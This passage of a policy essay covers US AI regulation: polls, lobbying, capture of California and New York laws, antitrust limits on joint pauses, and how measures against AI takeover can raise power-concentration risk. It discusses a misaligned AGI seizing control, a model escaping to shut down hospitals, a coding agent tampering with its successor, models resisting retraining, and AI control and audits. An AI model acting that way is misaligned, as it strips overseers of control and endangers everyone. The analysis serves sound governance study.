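Most Americans tell pollsters they want more regulation. Austin cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 57% favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

A pause is oddly more popular than regulation, perhaps because the question mentioned data centres, which people also dislike for their noise and electricity use. These answers probably reflect a general wish for caution more than support for any particular bill. They also don't show how many people would change their vote over AI, and politicians can safely ignore a view that 86% of voters hold if hardly any of them vote on it.

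AI companies spend money to influence regulation. In federal lobbying disclosures for 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million and Meta about $26 million, though Meta lobbies on much besides AI. Much more money has gone to campaign groups. Leading the Future, a political action committee that wants one light federal framework instead of state laws, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

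The first sum is more than six times the second. A legislator considering a strict bill has to weigh the risk of a well-funded opponent in the next election against the support of voters who approve of the bill but may not notice how their legislator voted. But the industry's split helps, because a politician who supports safeguards can now expect some money too.

### Have the companies captured the rules?

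Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator or the rule-making process comes to serve the firms it is meant to regulate. A company's support for a rule is not enough to show capture, since the company might support the rule because it is good. Opposition from a company is also not enough to show that a rule is tough.

The heaviest duties in SB 53 fall only on companies with over $500 million in revenue, so the law is a poor fit for the common suspicion that large AI companies want regulation because they can afford it and their smaller rivals can't. A future licensing system might fit that suspicion better.

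There is more evidence that companies weakened the rules than that they used them against startups. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a stronger predecessor of SB 53. SB 1047 had larger penalties and would have required developers to take steps against misuse of their models, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) reports that legislators then softened SB 53 after the technology industry lobbied them. Late amendments narrowed the whistleblower protections, and a whistleblower who wins can get a court order and legal fees but not damages, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California Charts the Frontier With First Law Setting Reporting and Compliance Requirements* (2025). New York's legislature passed fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat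 violations, and a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor agreed to sign only a version with fines a tenth as large and no ban.

Anthropic was not responsible for all of this. Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed. The people who negotiated the bill could confirm or deny that.

Because there are few experts, conflicts of interest are hard to avoid. Of the people who worked on the Carnegie report, one has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third works at the California emergency office that receives incident reports. A government that refused to hire anyone with such connections would struggle to find people who understood the subject, but officials who expect to work for a company later may be lenient with it now.

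A company's support for some policies is almost no evidence of whether it would accept real constraint. Export controls on chips, for example, may give safety work more time, but they also hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors. Support for a mandatory waiting period would be much better evidence, because the wait would hurt the leading company most by leaving the best model idle. If Anthropic kept pressing for one when a bill was close to passing, with no exemption it could use, that would be strong evidence that it accepts real constraint. If it praised the idea in essays and then helped defeat the bill, that would be strong evidence that it doesn't. Drafts and lobbying records are therefore better evidence than speeches, and the leaked draft counts against the company, though one draft is not a final position.

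Other companies fight rules openly. xAI has sued to block California's training data law, arguing that it unconstitutionally takes trade secrets and compels speech. Simpson's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that xAI also sued to block Colorado's AI law in April 2026. The suits suggest that even modest rules place some burden on companies. Sokhansanj expects companies to raise the same arguments against future transparency laws. If the courts agreed with xAI, requirements for frameworks and risk reports might be in danger too.

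The usual idea of capture also leaves out that the government has sometimes wanted to go faster than the companies. In September, Trump threatened to use "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" against companies that tried to slow AI down. An FTC official said the country needed "to win this SI race absolutely". An agency with that goal might discourage caution even if no company had lobbied it.

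### What an incident could change

Political will can appear quickly. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the American drug industry since 1959, and by the summer of 1962 his reform bill was in trouble. That July, *The Washington Post* reported that Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, had refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Both houses of Congress passed a strengthened bill unanimously, and President Kennedy signed it on 10 October. The law required drug companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it.

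The episode is encouraging for supporters of AI regulation, especially because Congress acted after a near miss that mostly spared Americans. But Kefauver had a bill ready, and Congress dropped the parts meant to lower drug prices, which had nothing to do with the scandal. Kelsey's agency also had the power to keep unsafe drugs off the market before the scandal. No American agency has that power over AI, so Congress would have to create one in a hurry or give the job to a body that has never done it.

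AI has already had several near misses, and the response has been mixed. After the Hugging Face attack and the incidents that followed, the federal government responded with a voluntary accord and an incident-reporting order that may have no legal basis, and California filed a lawsuit. Governments usually move more slowly, but none has yet passed a law that would have stopped the attack. Perhaps voters need to see people hurt before they demand more. An incident that mainly damaged computers is easy to forget, and companies can describe it as a bug they have fixed.

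A crisis might also lead governments to act against AI takeover but not against power concentration. If a model escaped and shut down hospitals, governments would face strong pressure to require testing and containment, but little pressure to limit what a president or chief executive may do with AI. Legislators in a hurry might give one of them more authority.

The bills legislators have ready when the next incident comes could matter a great deal. In early December, Bonta and a state senator introduced a California bill that would set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). Gavin Newsom, who vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, leaves office in January, so his successor would decide whether to sign this bill.

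## Whether guarding against one danger makes the other worse

Someone would have to enforce the speed limits in the California bill and decide when a company may exceed them. Used well, that authority would make an AI takeover less likely. But authority over the most capable AI is also a possible route to extreme power, so a measure against one danger can worsen the other. The same conflict arises in alignment itself, even without a law.

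### The alignment dilemma

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe the conflict as a dilemma about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does almost any intellectual work much better than people. Suppose first that an AGI is misaligned:

1. The AGI could overpower humanity if it tried.
2. Power and resources are useful for almost any goal, so it would have a reason to try.
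3. It would therefore be likely to take control, and humanity would lose its say over the future.

Now suppose that it is aligned:

1. The AGI does what the people directing it want.
2. Since the AGI could overpower humanity, those people now can too.
3. Some of them may want to, or a dictator may force them to help.

Critics of the argument about misaligned AGI mostly doubt that such a system would seek extreme power. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that a moderate amount of power may serve a goal about as well as an extreme amount. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that a far superior system could easily seize power, and that more resources always help with an open-ended goal such as maximising pleasure. Other critics expect an AGI to act on a jumble of learned habits rather than pursue one goal. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that any AGI could plan, and would therefore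 notice that power is useful. They accept that a misaligned system might be less dangerous if its goals were limited, and they call the argument credible but not proven.

They largely assume that an AGI could overpower humanity. This is easiest to believe if one system is far ahead of everything else. If several developers had AGI of similar ability, people might use some of the systems to resist another, unless the systems shared a fault or worked together.

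The argument about aligned AGI isn't true by definition, because it depends on whose goals the system serves. An AGI that gave weight to everyone's interests would leave nobody to exploit. But in practice, anyone who can retrain a model can change whose goals it serves, and a small amount of further training can undo a developer's safety training. Developers want to be able to correct a model whose goals turn out to be wrong, but the same ability lets whoever next controls the model redirect it. A partly aligned model could combine the two dangers if it followed instructions well enough to carry out a plot but didn't reliably refuse to join one.

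Better alignment would also remove a partial deterrent to seizing power. 80,000 Hours points out that people who want power may hesitate to use AI that might turn on them.

### Techniques that might ease the conflict

The usual alignment techniques worsen the conflict. Developers train models on ratings of their answers by people or by another AI that follows written principles. They can also alter a model's internal activity directly. These techniques all make a model more predictable and useful, whether the goals it is given are good or bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung still don't recommend giving up on alignment, since the misuse it makes possible may be a smaller risk than the takeover it prevents. They think robustness, AI control and, above all, good governance are also essential.

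Robustness means that a model keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar situations, including when someone tries to trick it. This should help against takeover and against misuse by customers. It helps less against a chief executive, who can retrain the model instead of tricking it. If a model could also resist retraining, nobody could easily fix a mistake in its original goals.

AI control uses monitoring and restrictions to keep a system from doing harm even if it is misaligned. Because it doesn't give anyone more precise influence over the system's goals, it looks like a better way to reduce one danger without worsening the other, though good control could also help a would-be dictator get useful work from a system they don't trust.

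Governance therefore has to provide much of the protection against both dangers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that governance measures seldom reduce one risk by increasing the other. They give the examples of less racing, outside risk assessments and clear liability for harm, all of which could lower both risks. They are probably right about those examples, but several of the best-known proposals would lower one risk and raise the other.

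### Measures that pull in opposite directions

Licensing would lower takeover risk by stopping careless developers from training frontier models, and limits on access would keep dangerous abilities from criminals. But concentration could rise if the cost of compliance drove out smaller developers. Armies and auditors would then have fewer independent systems to choose from, and a secret loyalty in one model would affect more users. In June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its own dominance. However, the cost of chips already keeps all but a few companies away from the frontier, so a licence that applied only to those companies might hardly change the number of developers. The number could fall a lot if the licence also covered much smaller models.

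A single national project is a worse tradeoff. It would end the race among domestic companies, so its leaders could delay a model without losing customers to a rival, and it might have tighter security. But it would put all the strongest AI under one chain of command and remove the rival developers whose systems could expose a hidden loyalty. The safety benefit is also uncertain, because other countries might see the project as a bid for dominance and speed up their own AI development. 80,000 Hours warns that even if a world with only one developer would be safer from takeover, the struggle to become that developer could push people to take reckless risks.

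A government that can block a model can stop one that looks likely to escape control, but it can also use that power to bargain with the developer. An official might approve a release only if the company removed a rule against helping with a coup, or might delay a model because its developer had annoyed the president. 80,000 Hours notes that stronger oversight of companies can make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials. Amodei would limit the power to four specific risks and wants protection against political favouritism. Enforcing those limits would require quick, independent courts. The government's own models should also have to pass the tests, since a president could misuse those most easily.

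Keeping the strongest models inside companies mainly protects against outsiders who would misuse them. It does little to reduce the risk of takeover, because a misaligned model inside a frontier company may have access to the computers on which its successors are trained. It would also give the company's executives AI that nobody else could match, which could substantially increase concentration risk if the arrangement lasted. A short delay for testing is easier to defend, especially if outside evaluators and several public bodies can use the model in the meantime.

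Open release of weights has roughly the opposite effects. Nobody has exclusive use of an open model, and independent researchers can study it for faults. But anybody can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it if it proves misaligned. Releasing weights also spreads power less evenly than it seems, because people need chips to run the model. If each copy needs eight chips, a company with a million chips can run 125,000 copies, while a university with 80 can run ten. Releasing the weights of models somewhat behind the frontier may therefore be a fair compromise. This would give many people capable AI for defence and research, although the strongest systems would stay with a few companies.

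### When the total risk hardly changes

Suppose a licensing law cuts the risk of AI takeover from 10% to 6% but raises the risk of extreme power concentration from 5% to 8%. The numbers are illustrative, and the example assumes that the two outcomes can't both happen.

Before: 10% + 5% = 15%

After: 6% + 8% = 14%

The total barely changes, so the decision depends on how bad each outcome is and whether people could recover from it. The table weights each risk by its harm, counting a permanent takeover as 1.

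| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes are permanent and equally bad | 10 + 5 = 15 | 6 + 8 = 14 |
| Takeover is permanent, but people recover from half of the concentrated regimes, with little lasting harm | 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 | 6 + 4 = 10 |
| Both are permanent, and concentration is twice as bad | 10 + 10 = 20 | 6 + 16 = 22 |

The law reduces the expected harm as long as concentration is less than a third worse than takeover, because it lowers the risk of takeover by four percentage points and raises the risk of concentration by three.

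Takeover is probably worse than power concentration on average, since it could kill everyone. A small ruling group would at least be human, its members might fall out or change their minds, and some rulers might let most people live comfortably. But AI could remove many of the ways dictatorships have ended. A global regime would face no foreign enemies, and 80,000 Hours doubts that unchecked rulers would stay benevolent even if they began that way. Concentration might therefore be almost as hard to reverse as takeover.

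On that view the law is worth passing, but only by a small margin. If it cut takeover risk to 8% instead of 6%, the total would rise to 16% and the law would do harm even if the two outcomes were equally bad. Nobody can estimate these risks accurately enough to rely on such a margin. It would be better to amend the law to limit the licensing agency and help new developers. If those changes kept concentration risk to 6%, the total would fall to 12%.

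### The antitrust dispute

Frontier companies that want to slow down together face a similar trade-off. Coordination could slow the race that makes AI takeover more likely, but it would also let the few leading companies agree on what they will and won't sell.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement without considering any justification, including deals between competitors to limit output. A joint pause looks much like such a deal. Even if a court did weigh the benefits and harms, safety might not count as a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court refused to let an engineers' association ban competitive bidding, even though the association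 argued that such bidding endangered the public.

The legal risk depends on how a pause works. The researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a scheme in which a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would stop work on it and notify other developers, who would stop work on similar models until the danger was under control. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, the legal risk is low, but so is the chance that everyone stops. A signed agreement is much riskier. Felstead thinks it would be easier to defend an intermediate version, in which each company has its own contract with a shared auditor. However, the commitments, inspections and penalties that make a pause work are also evidence of an agreement between competitors.

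In September, Amodei asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting work. On 18 September, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking to represent paying customers across the country. According to Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the subscribers claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement when they publicly supported Amodei's plan, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. The subscribers don't object to a company slowing down alone, or to companies asking for regulation.

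The subscribers may struggle to prove that an agreement existed, because welcoming a proposal is different from promising to follow it. But the suit could discourage cooperation even if it fails. Felstead points out that companies have to consider years of litigation and damages equal to three times the harm.

An antitrust exemption has little political support. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators had tried to put a narrow one into the annual defence bill. Senator Josh Hawley has since said that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the companies' request as broad, although Amodei had called for a narrow exemption. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal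 Trade Commission, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for both regulation and an exemption.

Some critics outside the government are equally suspicious. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request "a ruse". *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. A leading company can sincerely fear its own models and still benefit from an agreement that holds back its rivals, so the agreement's exact terms matter more than the company's motives.

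History gives some reason to be suspicious when companies cooperate to protect the public. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution control to delay fitting the equipment to their cars. The carmakers settled the case without admitting this. The programme may have spared them from having to compete on cleaner cars.

In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI &amp; Antitrust* (2026) collected the views of antitrust experts. Most opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety as an excuse for standards that limit competition. Another objected that antitrust agencies lack the expertise to weigh lost competition against safety, and that doing so would encourage other industries to argue that their own good causes justify limiting competition. Several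 suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan.

Companies can probably do some safety work together already. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that existing law leaves more room for it than people in the debate suggest. Joint testing and sharing information about dangers, two of the options in Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), don't require any company to hold back a product. An article in Lawfare proposes protecting such work with a law like the existing exemption for sharing cybersecurity information. A joint slowdown is harder. Justice Department guidance wouldn't fully solve the problem, because the department can't promise that customers or state attorneys general won't sue.

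Legislation would work better. Felstead argues that if a statute required developers to stop at certain capability levels, the antitrust problem would largely disappear, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring. Legislation would also carry less risk of concentrating power, because legislators would set the terms in public and the leading companies couldn't use a private agreement to shut out newcomers. A slowdown that covered every company could even reduce that risk, by making it less likely that one company's AI improves itself too quickly for others to catch up.

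### Measures meant to lower both risks

Security against insiders is one of the most promising measures. The approvals that guard against secret loyalties would also make it harder for a misaligned coding agent to tamper with its successor. But these approvals constrain a chief executive only if someone the executive can't fire must approve the most important changes. Secrecy can make a plot easier because fewer people know enough to report it, so employees still need to be able to speak to outsiders.

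Audits for hidden goals should also help with both dangers, though they are still unreliable. Even with better tools, an auditor looking for hidden goals would find nothing wrong if an army openly trained its robots to obey the president above the law. A dictator could use the same tools to find and remove a model's reluctance to obey illegal orders. Auditors therefore need to compare a model's goals with published rules that its owner can't change alone, and to report to somebody besides the owner.

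Transparency has fewer drawbacks if companies disclose what their strongest internal models can do, who may use them, and what rules the models follow, but not how they were trained. This would help outsiders notice either a dangerous model or an executive with exclusive access to one, whereas disclosing training methods would mainly help rivals. But news that one company was far ahead might cause what 80,000 Hours calls a "scramble for power", in which others try to seize control first. Governments could reduce that danger by requiring regular reports from every frontier company, so that nobody suddenly learns of a large lead.

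Several independent overseers would make it harder for one person to capture the system. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) takes this idea furthest. It treats advanced AI as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and businesses, and proposes that each of the four check the others. The scheme is meant for liberal democracies, which already have institutions that can share power. Giving AI systems a part in the checking is risky unless they are aligned, so the scheme can't replace work to prevent AI takeover.

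The number of overseers matters less than how they get their jobs and what they can do. If one president appoints them all, they may fail together. If a company can choose among them, it will tend to pick the most lenient. Giving each of them a veto solves that problem but makes mistakes more common. Suppose each of three overseers has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a safe model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is:

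1 − 0.9^3 = 0.271, or 27.1%

A company that had a quarter of its safe models blocked would push hard to bypass the overseers. Requiring two of the three to agree would cut wrongful blocks to 2.8%, but a dangerous model could then get through even if one overseer had spotted the problem. A reasonable compromise would let any one overseer impose a short delay and require two for a longer ban. The same rule should apply in an emergency, because if a president acting alone could suspend the overseers, the checks would fail when a coup was most likely.
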